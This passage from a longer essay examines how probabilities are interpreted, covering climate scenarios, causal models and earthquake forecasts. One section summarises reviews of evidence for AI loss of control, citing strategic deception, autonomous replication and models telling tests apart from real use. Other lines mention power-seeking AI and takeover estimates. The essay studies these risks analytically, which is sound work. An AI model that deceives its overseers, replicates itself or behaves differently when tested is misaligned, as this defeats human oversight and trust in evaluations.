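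Treating the scenarios as equally likely also involves a choice, because the probabilities depend on how the scenarios are divided. The 40 scenarios form four families, one for each storyline. The A1 family has three groups, one of which relies heavily on fossil fuels, and each of the other families has one group. The fossil-intensive group has a probability of 1/6, or 17 percent, if the six groups are equally likely, but 1/4 × 1/3, or 8 percent, if the four families are equally likely and so are the three groups within A1.

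Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), two leading members of the scenario team, replied in July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments, but society has only one future, and each choice depends on earlier ones. The assumptions are also linked. Rapid gains in productivity can't occur with zero economic growth, so a computer that draws each assumption separately may generate impossible combinations.

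Schneider answered that natural scientists, too, often have to estimate probabilities for systems they can't measure. *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities*, another part of the IPCC's own 2001 assessment, also describes such estimates as unavoidable for many potentially important climatic events, and calls them degrees of belief.

Without repeated experiments, the probabilities can't be frequencies, but Schneider was asking for degrees of belief. The point about human choice is harder to answer. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) consider it largely intractable to predict people who react to the prediction. A forecast of high emissions would make itself wrong if it alarmed governments into cutting them. This problem is smaller for the scenarios of 2000, because they hold climate policy fixed, but governments could still respond by changing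 their energy or transport policies.

Schneider's prediction about users came true within weeks. Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), quoted the panel's statement that no scenario was the most likely and "therefore" assumed that all 35 they used were equally likely. They combined these with 25 values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and five values for each of three other factors:

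35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 model runs

Wigley and Raper calculated a 90 percent probability that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9°C, and a 0.6 percent probability that it would exceed 5.8°C. These figures assume that the scenarios are equally likely, but the scenario team had only declined to rank them, which is different from judging them equal. Wigley and Raper wrote that the assumption needed further investigation.

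### A high scenario read as a forecast

Schenk and Lensink mention a 2004 book that treated the fossil-intensive scenario as "business as usual". The same thing happened on a larger scale with RCP8.5, the highest of four standard pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Its developers placed the pathway near the top of the range that earlier scenarios without climate policy had produced. But it was the only one of the four built without climate policy, and many studies used it to represent what would happen if governments did nothing.

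In 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that emissions this high would generally require coal use to increase fivefold by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year because it matched total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1 percent. This match is weak evidence about 2100, since the pathways differ little in their first decades.

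A study of crop losses under RCP8.5 can be sound as an estimate of the losses given that pathway, but it is a mistake to quote that estimate as the losses to expect. It is hard to know whether official probabilities would have prevented this mistake, since people could have ignored them as they ignored the advice to use the full range of scenarios. Any probabilities from 2000 would also have become outdated as solar power got cheaper.

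### Later attempts to assign likelihoods

In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019), Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked climate experts to compare possible ranges of emissions in 2100, two at a time. Suppose an expert thinks range A is three times as likely as B, and B twice as likely as C. The three are in the ratio 6:2:1, which gives probabilities of 67, 22 and 11 percent. Six ranges make 15 pairs, so the answers also show whether an expert is consistent.

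The 66 experts in the combined results disagreed widely, but most of them clearly did not consider the ranges equally likely. For a future in which current trends continued with at most mild climate policies, only 5 percent of them had a median estimate within the range of the highest scenario family, 104 to 115 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and none had a higher one. An expert with a median of 70 billion tonnes could still consider 110 billion fairly likely, so the 5 percent is not the probability that the experts gave to such emissions.

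Many of the experts had helped develop the scenarios, so they may share the field's assumptions. Their medians were typically much lower than those from six computer models (58 against 87 billion tonnes). Some people declined to take part because they objected to assigning probabilities to scenarios.

*Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the emissions that each standard pathway requires with those in probabilistic simulations from four models of the economy and energy system. It concludes that SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, is unlikely for the second half of the century.

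A compromise is to assign probabilities only within each storyline. It is hard to say how fast the world economy will grow, but easier if one assumes that globalisation proceeds quickly. Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, did this for the storylines of 2000, using 750 runs of an energy model. In the formula

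P(emissions) = Σ P(storyline) × P(emissions | storyline)

they estimated the second factor and left the first to the reader. Without climate policy, total emissions over the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. The ranges within each storyline still depend on expert judgement, but the method avoids combining assumptions that don't belong together.

### Storylines of physical events

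Climate scientists also use "storyline" for a chain of physical events. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues, who set out this approach in 2018, define a storyline as a physically consistent account of how a past event unfolded or how a future one plausibly could. They assign it no prior probability, and ask what drives each step and what would follow if the starting conditions held.

One reason to publish climate scenarios without probabilities is that climate models agree much better about heat and moisture than about winds. If half the models predict 20 percent more rain in a region and the other half predict 20 percent less, their average is no change, which none of them predicts. Two storylines, one wet and one dry, would be more useful than that average to someone designing a reservoir.

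A published example concerns the floods in Colorado in September 2013, when parts of the state received almost a year's rain in a week. The storyline takes the weather pattern as given:

1. A slow-moving weather system draws moist tropical air towards the Rocky Mountains.
2. Human emissions have warmed the air, which can hold about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree.
3. The mountains force the air upward, where it cools and the vapour condenses into rain.
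4. Condensation releases heat, which strengthens the updraught and draws in more moist air.

In 2017, Pardeep Pall and colleagues simulated that week twice, once as it happened and once with the human influence on the climate removed. They found that human influence had made the rain about 30 percent heavier and, given the large-scale weather, had made a week that wet at least 1.3 times as likely.

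Martin Hoerling and colleagues had asked a different question in 2014, namely how often such extreme September rain occurs there under any weather pattern. They concluded that climate change had probably made it less likely. Both results can be right, because

P(pattern and extreme rain) = P(pattern) × P(extreme rain | pattern)

If the pattern had become 25 percent rarer, the probability of extreme rain from it would have been multiplied by 0.75 × 1.3, or 0.975, a slight fall. The storyline covers only the second factor. It explains why the flood was so bad and how much worse a similar one could be in a warmer climate, but not how often to expect one.

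In 2017, Giuseppe Zappa and Shepherd applied the method to future climate. They found that, for a given amount of global warming, winter rain in the Mediterranean declines most if the upper air in the tropics warms strongly and the winds high above the Arctic strengthen. The difference between their storylines was as large as the effect of several degrees of global warming.

A vivid chain of events can also seem more probable than it is, as the invasion of Poland did to Tversky and Kahneman's analysts. A storyline comes without a probability that could correct this impression, and whoever chooses the storylines can choose alarming or comforting ones.

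### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The usual criticism of omitting probabilities is that a decision requires some weighting of the scenarios. A town can't prepare for every physically possible flood, and if it builds for one and ignores another, it has weighted them in practice. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, reply that the weighting can come at the end. They start with the options, look for one that does reasonably well across many scenarios, and then find the conditions under which it would fail. The usual approach is to agree on probabilities first and then choose the best option.

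Suppose a town is choosing a sea wall. The table shows invented total costs, including flood damage, in millions of dollars.

| | Small rise in sea level | Medium rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| High wall | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Low wall on foundations that allow it to be raised | 25 | 45 | 95 |

The adaptable wall is never the cheapest option, but it never costs over $15 million more than the cheapest. It has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability of a large rise is between 12.5 and 70 percent, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between small and medium rises. Two councillors who put the probability of a large rise at 15 percent and 60 percent can therefore still agree on the adaptable wall.

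The council still needs probabilities with this method, since someone who puts the chance of a large rise at 2 percent should prefer the low wall. But the question is much easier, because the council only needs to decide whether the probability falls within a wide range. Lempert and colleagues describe a climate policy study with a similar result, which calculated how probable severe damage and high climate variability would have to be to justify abandoning a proposed strategy.

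The result depends on which scenarios and options are in the table. If the sea could rise above every wall, the best choice might be to move the town, but the table has neither that scenario nor that option. Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts make subjective choices about models, ranges and strategies, and say that critics should ask which plausible ones are missing. They also recommend the usual approach where science can define the problem well or where there are few ways to hedge.

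### Kay and King on unique events

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue more broadly against using probabilities in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They accept probabilities for games of chance and for events with stable frequencies, such as deaths in a large population. For most important decisions, they argue, people don't know all the possible outcomes, so they can't assign probabilities across them. They think people should instead ask "What is going on here?", build the best account they can and invite others to challenge it. Kay and King also favour plans that would still work if the account turned out to be wrong.

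One of Kay and King's examples is Barack Obama's decision in 2011 to send troops to a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Advisers put the probability that he was there at anywhere from 40 to 95 percent. Obama treated it as a coin flip and later said that such figures had disguised the uncertainty. They think he was right to admit that he didn't know and had to decide anyway. But "a coin flip" is itself a rough probability, and the raid would have been much harder to justify if the advisers had agreed on 1 percent.

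In an earlier column, Kay compares such decisions to a criminal trial. A jury convicts a husband of murdering his wife because it believes the prosecution's account, even though some detail of it is almost certainly wrong, and not because most murdered wives are killed by their husbands. The example shows that a statistic about a group can be a poor basis for judging one person. But a jury only needs to be confident that some version of events in which the defendant is guilty is true, which can be very probable even if every detailed version is improbable.

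Kay also suggests that people who rate a detailed story as more likely than a simpler one are judging whether it is believable, not how probable it is. This explanation fits the Polish example less well, because the analysts gave numerical probabilities. Kay concedes that narratives are risky, since people look for evidence that confirms the ones they already hold. He adds that whenever he presents alternative scenarios, someone asks what he thinks will really happen, as Schneider would have expected.

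### Loss-of-control scenarios for AI

Some AI assessments also describe scenarios without settling on probabilities. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarise the research for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They describe scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, and report that experts disagree about how likely these are. They also consider it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

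This approach makes it easier for people who disagree about probabilities to work together. The contributors include Malcolm Murray, whose team at SaferAI estimated the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and Sayash Kapoor, who considers probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable for policy. But Bengio and colleagues say that understanding the risks will let institutions respond to each one in proportion to its "severity and likelihood". A government that wants to do this for loss of control has to find the likelihood elsewhere or estimate it itself. The new edition, however, includes more forecasts than the first, drawing partly on work by the Forecasting Research Institute.

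*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and the ability to replicate, and grades the evidence in words. For each study, three team members independently judged whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. The possible grades run from "highly implausible" to "highly plausible", with "speculative" for evidence that is too weak or contradictory to point either way.

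Their overall grade for loss of control is "weakly plausible". They stress that the grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. A reader could easily take "weakly plausible" to mean "unlikely". But Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties realistically without unacceptable risk. The evidence for those properties might then never earn a high grade, however likely the danger was.

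The grades show where the evidence is weak, which a single probability would not. Strategic deception is graded "weakly plausible" based on seven assessments, but it is unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or reproducing patterns in response to artificial prompts. Autonomous replication is graded "speculative" because the only two studies have conflicting results. A funder could use this to decide which experiments to pay for next.

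The review grades situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would make it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". The review covers AI systems only up to mid-2025. Bengio and colleagues report that it has since become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so the grade may be out of date.

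Uuk and colleagues also don't model how the eight properties would combine to cause a loss of control, and they leave out cases in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI. Their grades therefore apply to possible parts of a causal chain, but not to a whole chain. No later event could show that "weakly plausible" was badly calibrated, but other researchers can check the grades by scoring the same 19 studies themselves.

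## What the number means in each case

The numbers in the eight cases are of different kinds, so later events can provide evidence against some of them but little evidence against others. The 1 in 20,000 for a core melt is an estimated rate, the 5 percent for a takeover by AI is one person's confidence, and the 99 percent in Newcomb's problem is given as part of the problem.

| Case | Structure | Source of the numbers | Conditional on | What would count against them |
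|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence diagrams | Arrows between decisions, chance events and utility | None needed to test for incentives | Correct arrows and an agent that decides optimally | An experiment that reveals a missing arrow |
| Newcomb's problem | A common cause behind the choice and the prediction | The story itself | The player's choice, or an intervention on it | Nothing |
| Reactor study | Event trees and fault trees | Failure records and judgement | Two US reactor designs of the early 1970s | Many more core melts in similar reactors |
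| Power-seeking AI | A chain of six premises | One person's judgement | For each premise, the premises before it | Very little, since there is only one outcome |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Bayesian networks of attack steps | Incident reports, experts and a language model | Fixed defences and unrestricted access to the AI system | Trials of single steps, or damage that barely rises |
| Household and driving monitor | A Markov chain | Counts from recorded runs | The same agent, tasks and surroundings | Different frequencies in new runs |
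| Bayesian guardrail | A weighted set of theories | Prior weights and data | For its guarantees, the true theory being in the set | Harm more often than the stated ceiling |
| Climate scenarios | Storylines and computer models | None published | No new climate policy | Emissions outside the whole range, for the set of scenarios |

Each of the main interpretations of probability fits some rows of this table and has trouble with others.

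### Frequencies and the reference class

The household monitor's probabilities are frequencies, because they come from counting what happened in recorded runs. A frequency describes a group of cases, and each case belongs to many groups. In the disk example, work was lost in 1.8 percent of all logged deletions but in only 1 percent of those that followed a technician's visit. A deletion after a visit counts towards both figures. In a group containing only that deletion, the frequency is either 0 or 100 percent.

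Philosophers call the choice between these groups the reference class problem. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted that frequencies cannot solve it for a single case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. His position is consistent, but it leaves the owner of the folder without a probability.

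Hans Reichenbach, who also defended the frequency view, recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. But narrowing a group leaves fewer cases, which makes its statistics less reliable. Someone who sorts 500 deletions by file type, age and owner may soon have groups of five, where a single loss gives a rate of 20 percent. The reactor record has the same difficulty, since neither the worldwide count of melts nor the American one is limited to the reactors that Rasmussen's team studied.

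Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability that gives any guidance. Someone who counts equally likely possibilities has to decide how to divide them up, and that choice changed the probability of the fossil-intensive climate scenarios from 17 to 8 percent. Someone who treats probability as a physical tendency has to say which features of the set-up matter. Treating probability as a degree of belief avoids the problem only if any degree of belief is acceptable. If beliefs should fit the evidence, the believer must choose which frequency to match.

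In medicine, for example, Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients, partly to avoid the reference class problem. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that doctors would still have to decide which objective considerations are relevant to each patient.

Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic kind, although textbooks usually define P(B | A) from unconditional probabilities. On his view, "the probability of loss" is incomplete without a condition such as "given a deletion after a visit", so the conditions in the table would be part of what each number means.

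### Tendencies that run one way

A physical tendency, or propensity, belongs to a particular set-up. This interpretation suits the pumps in a reactor, since an engineer can change a pump's tendency to fail by replacing its motor. But the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1985 that tendencies can't be probabilities, because causes have tendencies to produce their effects and not the reverse. A positive test has no tendency to have come from a sick patient, even though a sick patient has a tendency to test positive. Probability theory allows the reversal, because whenever P(positive | sick) exists, Bayes' theorem also gives P(sick | positive), as long as the test has some chance of coming out positive.

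In *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, Humphreys derives a contradiction from an example in which a photon may reach a half-silvered mirror and may then pass through it. In the example, the photon has a 0.8 tendency to reach the mirror. If it does, it has a 0.5 tendency to pass through, and if it doesn't, it can't pass through.

1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0) = 1.
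2. But nothing that happens later can alter the photon's tendency to reach the mirror. Given that it passes through, that tendency is still 0.8.

This became known as Humphreys' paradox, although *Potentiality realism* (2023) endorses the physicist Leslie Ballentine's remark that it is really a theorem. Ballentine and others have proposed separate mathematical rules for propensities, without Bayes' theorem.

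Christopher McCurdy and David Miller instead rejected the second step. They say the propensity belongs to the whole arrangement at the start, which tends to produce photons that both reach the mirror and pass through. No arrangement produces a photon that passes through without reaching the mirror, so the answer is 1. Humphreys objects that this keeps the arithmetic by giving up any physical relation between the two events. Giving up that relation is a serious problem for a theory of what propensities are, but it matters little to an engineer using an event tree, who mainly wants to know how strongly the plant tends to produce each complete path.

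Donald Gillies explains the probability in terms of long-run frequencies. One machine makes 800 frisbees a day, 1 percent of them defective, and another makes 200, 2 percent of them defective. On average, 8 of the 12 defective frisbees come from the first machine. If someone picks a frisbee at random every day and counts only the defective ones, about two-thirds of those will have come from the first machine. Humphreys replies that this again makes the probability relative to a group of cases, which propensities were supposed to avoid. In *The Chances of Propensities*, Suárez (2017) distinguishes propensities, which explain chances, from statistical models, which represent those chances as probabilities, and from frequencies, which are used to test the models.

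Causal models avoid the contradiction because they distinguish observing an event from intervening to cause it. Suppose a laboratory clerk changes every result to "positive". A doctor can then learn nothing from the results about who is sick, so P(sick | do(positive)) is the share of patients who are sick. For untampered results, P(sick | positive) is higher. Likewise, in the photon example, P(reached | passed) is 1 and P(reached | do(passed)) is 0.8. Humphreys' first step is correct for observations, and his second for interventions.

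This answers the paradox well but concedes part of his point, because Bayes' theorem does not directly turn P(loss | do(delete)) into a probability of deletion given loss. Some authors think even this concession is unnecessary. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that probabilities after an intervention are a kind of conditional probability, and *Position* (2025) argues that ordinary probability can answer causal questions if the modeller writes down "the probability of everything".

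For the disk, the modeller could add a switch to the model with two settings, "the agent follows its habits" and "the agent deletes every folder". Given the second setting, the ordinary conditional probability of loss is 5 percent. The modeller still has to make the causal assumption that flipping the switch leaves the technician's visits unchanged. Gillies (2002), in *Causality, propensity, and bayesian networks*, also distinguishes a causal network from a network of propensities, but considers the first a useful guide to building the second.

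### Fixed mechanisms and unknown inputs

Judea Pearl's structural causal models need no tendencies, because nothing inside them happens by chance. The background variables fix all the others, as *Intuitionistic j-Do-Calculus in Topos Causal Models* (2025) notes. In the disk model, if u₁ is 0.7, u₂ is 0.1 and u₄ is 0.3, then no technician came, the folder contains the only copy of some work and the backup fails, so deletion is certain to lose work. If u₁ is 0.3 instead, the technician did come and the folder doesn't contain the only copy of anything, so deletion is certain to be harmless. The 5 percent is the total probability of the background values for which deletion loses work.

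On this reading, probability enters only through factors that the model leaves out. This works well for disks, pumps and software, but less obviously for radioactive decay, which most physicists consider fundamentally random. The reading also explains why an interventional probability assumes that the intervention does not change the probabilities of the unmodelled factors, an assumption that *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) states explicitly.

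The reading leaves open what those background probabilities are. According to *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?*, Pearl and several other pioneers of Bayesian networks took the networks' probabilities to be degrees of belief, while Richard Neapolitan suggested an objective interpretation. In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz describes causal models whose probabilities represent objective chances.

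Sometimes the choice hardly matters. Whether a roulette ball lands on red or black depends on how fast the croupier spins the wheel, and a tiny change in speed switches the colour. Almost any smooth distribution of speeds makes red and black about equally common, so two people with different beliefs about the croupier's spin will still agree on the odds. Suárez traces this account of chance to Henri Poincaré and Johannes von Kries. The disk has no such mechanism. The probability of loss changes if the technician comes half as often, so a figure from one office may be wrong for another.

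Pearl's approach also gives meaning to interventions that nobody can carry out. On his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, he considers the effect of obesity on health. Doctors can change a patient's diet or exercise but can't set obesity directly, so critics say its effect is vague. Pearl answers that the functions in the model define the effect, whether or not anyone can set obesity directly. This definition doesn't provide a way to test the number.

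A model with probability tables instead of functions can determine less. Galhotra and Halpern (2024) explain in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* that such a model may give only a range of probabilities for a statement about interventions. They also explain that certain independence assumptions, which they consider often realistic, reduce the range to a single value.

### Degrees of belief

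Carlsmith gives his 5 percent as a degree of belief. It is not a frequency or, in any obvious way, a physical tendency. Two well-known arguments conclude that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability.

The betting argument assumes that people will trade tickets at prices that match their beliefs. Someone who held both groups of students' beliefs about causes of death would assign 58 percent to natural causes as a whole, but 73 percent in total to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. A bookmaker could sell this person three tickets for a total of 73 cents, one for each category, which each pay $1 if a randomly chosen death falls into that category. The bookmaker could then buy from the same person, for 58 cents, a ticket that pays $1 for any natural death. The payouts cancel, and the bookmaker keeps 15 cents whatever the cause of death.

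People whose beliefs obey the rules of probability can't lose in this way. But tickets are a strange measure of belief in a catastrophe, because the winner may not survive to collect. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in Britain placed a bet before the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended.

The accuracy argument, which James Joyce published in 1998, builds on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti and doesn't involve money. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that a safeguard works and a 60 percent chance that it fails. A common measure of inaccuracy squares the distance between each probability and the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't, and adds the results. The forecaster's total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether the safeguard works or fails. Someone who gave 50 percent to each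 would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which is lower and so more accurate. For any beliefs that break the rules of probability, some set of beliefs that obeys them is closer to the truth whatever happens.

Neither argument picks out one number. Thorstad's 0.00002 percent can obey the rules as well as Kokotajlo's 65 percent does. David Lewis proposed a further constraint in 1980, the Principal Principle, which links belief to objective chance:

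C(A | the chance of A is x) = x

Here C is a reasonable person's degree of belief before seeing any evidence. Someone who knows only that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads should be 50 percent confident that it will. The principle does not apply to someone with better information, such as a person who has already seen the coin land. If the chance itself is uncertain, the right degree of belief is the average of the possible chances, weighted by how confident the person is in each. A user who is 90 percent sure that the chance of losing work is 5 percent, and 10 percent sure that it is 20 percent, should be 6.5 percent confident of a loss.

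The principle helps only when an event has a chance that can be known. For one-off events, forecasters can instead score many predictions together. If someone gives a 20 percent probability to each of 100 unrelated events, about 20 should happen. If 35 do, luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

Good calibration isn't enough, though. Suppose half of those events had a 40 percent chance and the other half had none. A forecaster who gave 20 percent to everything would be well calibrated, with an expected squared error of 0.16 per event. One who could tell the two groups apart, and gave 40 percent to the first and zero to the second, would have an expected squared error of 0.12.

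Scoring forecasts in bulk also brings back the reference class problem, because someone has to choose which questions belong together. A good score on elections and prices is evidence about a forecast of AI takeover only if the same skill applies to forecasting AI takeover.

### Sets of probabilities

Someone who knows that a coin is fair might give heads a probability of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about a new AI system might give the same probability to the system failing its next task, despite having much less information. To represent this difference, some philosophers and statisticians describe a belief with a set of probabilities. The set for heads contains only 0.5, while the set for the system's failure might contain every value from 0.1 to 0.8.

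Adam Elga objected in 2010 that such sets give bad advice about bets. Suppose someone offers two bets on whether the system will fail, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if the system fails and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if the system fails and loses $10 if it doesn't.

If p is the probability of failure, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and bet B is worth 25p − 10. A person with a single probability will always accept at least one, since A is worth taking when p is below 0.6 and B when p is above 0.4. But if a person has a set of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and B between −$7.50 and $10. A rule that allows them to refuse any bet whose value is negative for some probability in the set allows them to refuse both, which is foolish because taking both gains $5 for certain.

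One reply is to judge the two choices as a single plan, which rules out refusing both bets because accepting both is better for every probability in the set. Elga had anticipated this reply. By the time of the second offer, the first is in the past, and it seems odd that two people with the same beliefs and the same current offer should choose differently because of a past one. Sarah Moss replied in 2015 that a person may reasonably act on one probability in the set and later change their mind, as people do in moral dilemmas. A person could also keep the set as a description of belief but use its midpoint, here 0.45, to choose. They would then accept both bets, but the width of the set would no longer affect the choice.

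Elga's example shows that a set of probabilities needs a good decision rule, but it doesn't show that a single number is always better. If one option is best under every probability in the set, no special rule is needed. For example, the town with three possible sea walls could choose the adaptable one if its probabilities for a large rise all lay between 12.5 and 70 percent.

A set that is too wide has a different problem, which is that evidence may never narrow it. Someone who starts with a strong enough belief in a high rate of surprises will still expect a high rate after 500 uneventful deletions. If the starting set includes such beliefs of every strength, its upper end stays close to 1 even after 5 million uneventful deletions.

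### A 70 percent chance of an earthquake

In 1999, a US Geological Survey working group put the chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the San Francisco Bay region between 2000 and 2030 at 70 percent, plus or minus 10 percent. The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark asked in a 2003 paper what this meant. *What is the chance of an earthquake* (2018), a reading group's commentary on the paper, calls the mathematical definition of probability the easiest part of the problem.

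The working group based its forecast on measurements of how fast the ground moves, experts' opinions about how the faults divide into segments, computer simulations and several models of when earthquakes occur. The forecast isn't a frequency in the ordinary sense, because the years from 2000 to 2030 happen only once, and it isn't simply somebody's degree of belief either. Freedman and Stark complained that the group treated frequencies as probabilities in some parts of the calculation, assumed equally likely outcomes in others, and used expert opinion in ways inconsistent with Bayes' theorem.

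The step from rates to probabilities shows how much depends on the model. Stark's lecture notes, *P-values, Probability, Priors, Rabbits, Quantifauxcation, and Cargo-Cult Statistics*, warn that "rates are not probabilities". Suppose a region has one large earthquake every 25 years on average. The chance of at least one in the next 30 years could be:

- 100 percent, if they come exactly 25 years apart
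- 70 percent, if they come at random at a constant rate, since 1 − e^(−30/25) = 0.70
- 45 percent, if they come in pairs and the pairs come at random, since 1 − e^(−30/50) = 0.45

The real models also differ, though less neatly. According to USGS's *Earthquake Odds*, large earthquakes were frequent in the Bay region in the late 1800s and became much rarer after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, which relieved strain on most of the faults. Some models forecast that large earthquakes will stay rare for some time.

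The "plus or minus 10 percent" is also hard to interpret. If the 70 percent is a degree of belief, it is unclear what the group was uncertain about. If it estimates a real chance, the range could express doubt about that chance, but only the doubts the group included in its calculation. Freedman and Stark concluded that the 70 percent was best understood as the output of a model whose link to real earthquakes was unclear. They advised residents to bolt down their houses and secure their water heaters, advice that makes sense for a wide range of probabilities.

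USGS's *Earthquake Probabilities in the San Francisco Bay Region* describes the probabilities as "the product of model calculations". The USGS update gave a probability of 62 percent for 2003 to 2032. USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) used newer data and a new model, and gave 72 percent.

Waiting to see what happens is a weak test of such numbers. No earthquake of that size struck the region in the first 25 years. Assuming a constant rate, the chance of this was 37 percent under the 70 percent forecast and 74 percent under a rival forecast of 30 percent. This record therefore favours the rival by only two to one.

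### A probability of a frequency, or a belief with a grade

Risk analysts have disagreed for decades about how to report this kind of double uncertainty. The nuclear engineer George Apostolakis argued in 1990 that safety assessments need only one kind of probability, degree of belief, but use it at two levels. A model of the world contains quantities such as a pump's failure rate, and analysts assign degrees of belief to the possible values. This is the same idea as Kaplan and Garrick's "probability of frequency".

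The second level matters even when the overall figure stays the same. Suppose one analyst is sure that a type of pump fails 1 percent of the time. Another thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the type is good and fails 0.1 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance that it is bad and fails 9.1 percent of the time. Both give a 1 percent probability that a given pump fails. For two pumps of this type, otherwise independent, the probability that both fail is:

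- for the first analyst, 0.01² = 0.0001
- for the second, 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² = 0.00083

The second figure is eight times as large. If one pump fails, the second analyst's estimate of the chance that the other will fail rises from 1 to 8 percent, while the first analyst's doesn't change.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguished six levels of analysis in 1996. In order, they are identifying a hazard, a worst case, a plausible upper bound, a best estimate, a single risk curve, and a family of risk curves that shows how much the experts disagree. She argued that the right level depends on the decision. A worst case may be enough if the remedy is cheap. Upper bounds are a poor way to rank risks, because one analyst may set a far more cautious bound than another.

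Terje Aven has criticised the "probability of frequency", in which an analyst spreads belief over the possible values of a frequency, for events that have no natural population. An engineer can picture thousands of similar pumps, but the frequency with which AI takes power from humanity would require thousands of imaginary histories, so the analyst is uncertain about something that does not exist. Aven wants analysts to give a degree of belief and describe the knowledge behind it. In 2009, he and Roger Flage proposed grading that knowledge. It is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts agree, and the phenomena are well understood. It is weak if one or more of these conditions clearly fails, and moderate otherwise.

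By this standard, the failure rates of common pumps are based on strong knowledge, while the six premises about power-seeking AI are based on weak knowledge. The estimates of AI-assisted cyberattack are mixed, because there is some data on the baseline damage but very little on the effect of AI.

A grade can't be used in a calculation, so it would not have revealed that the two pumps were eight times as likely to fail together. There is also no rule for comparing a 3 percent risk based on strong knowledge with a 1 percent risk based on weak knowledge, and Aven leaves that to the decision-maker. It probably makes most sense to choose between a grade and a distribution over frequencies by subject. The distribution is more informative when there is a population of similar cases, as there is for pumps and phishing attacks. For other subjects, using a grade makes it less likely that readers will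 mistake guesses for data.

### Numbers read as the wrong kind

Someone who reads the fictional robotics company's limit of 1 in 20,000 as a forecast will wrongly conclude that the coding agent is safe because its owners require it to be. The opposite mistake is to read an estimate as permission, for example by assuming that a plant with an estimated accident rate of 1 in 20,000 is allowed that many accidents.

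Reading a model's output as unconditional is most dangerous when the output is very small. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about the risk of disaster from particle colliders. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation is flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The overall risk is then

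0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

which is 11 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

Using a ceiling as a best estimate causes the reverse error. For the server update, the guardrail's cautious rule gave 0.90 and the average over the theories gave 0.077. Over ten similar updates, the ceilings would add up to nine expected harmful updates, and the averages to fewer than one. The ceiling is useful for deciding whether to block a single action, but not for predicting how many accidents a company will have.

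People also mistake changes in belief for changes in the world. When Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5 percent to more than 10, the danger had not necessarily doubled, because the increase came partly from reconsidering the same arguments. A 5 percent belief can't be budgeted for like a 5 percent accident rate. An insurer with 1,000 cars and that accident rate can expect about 50 accidents a year and set premiums to pay for them, but a government that gives a single catastrophe a 5 percent probability will face either the whole loss or none of it.
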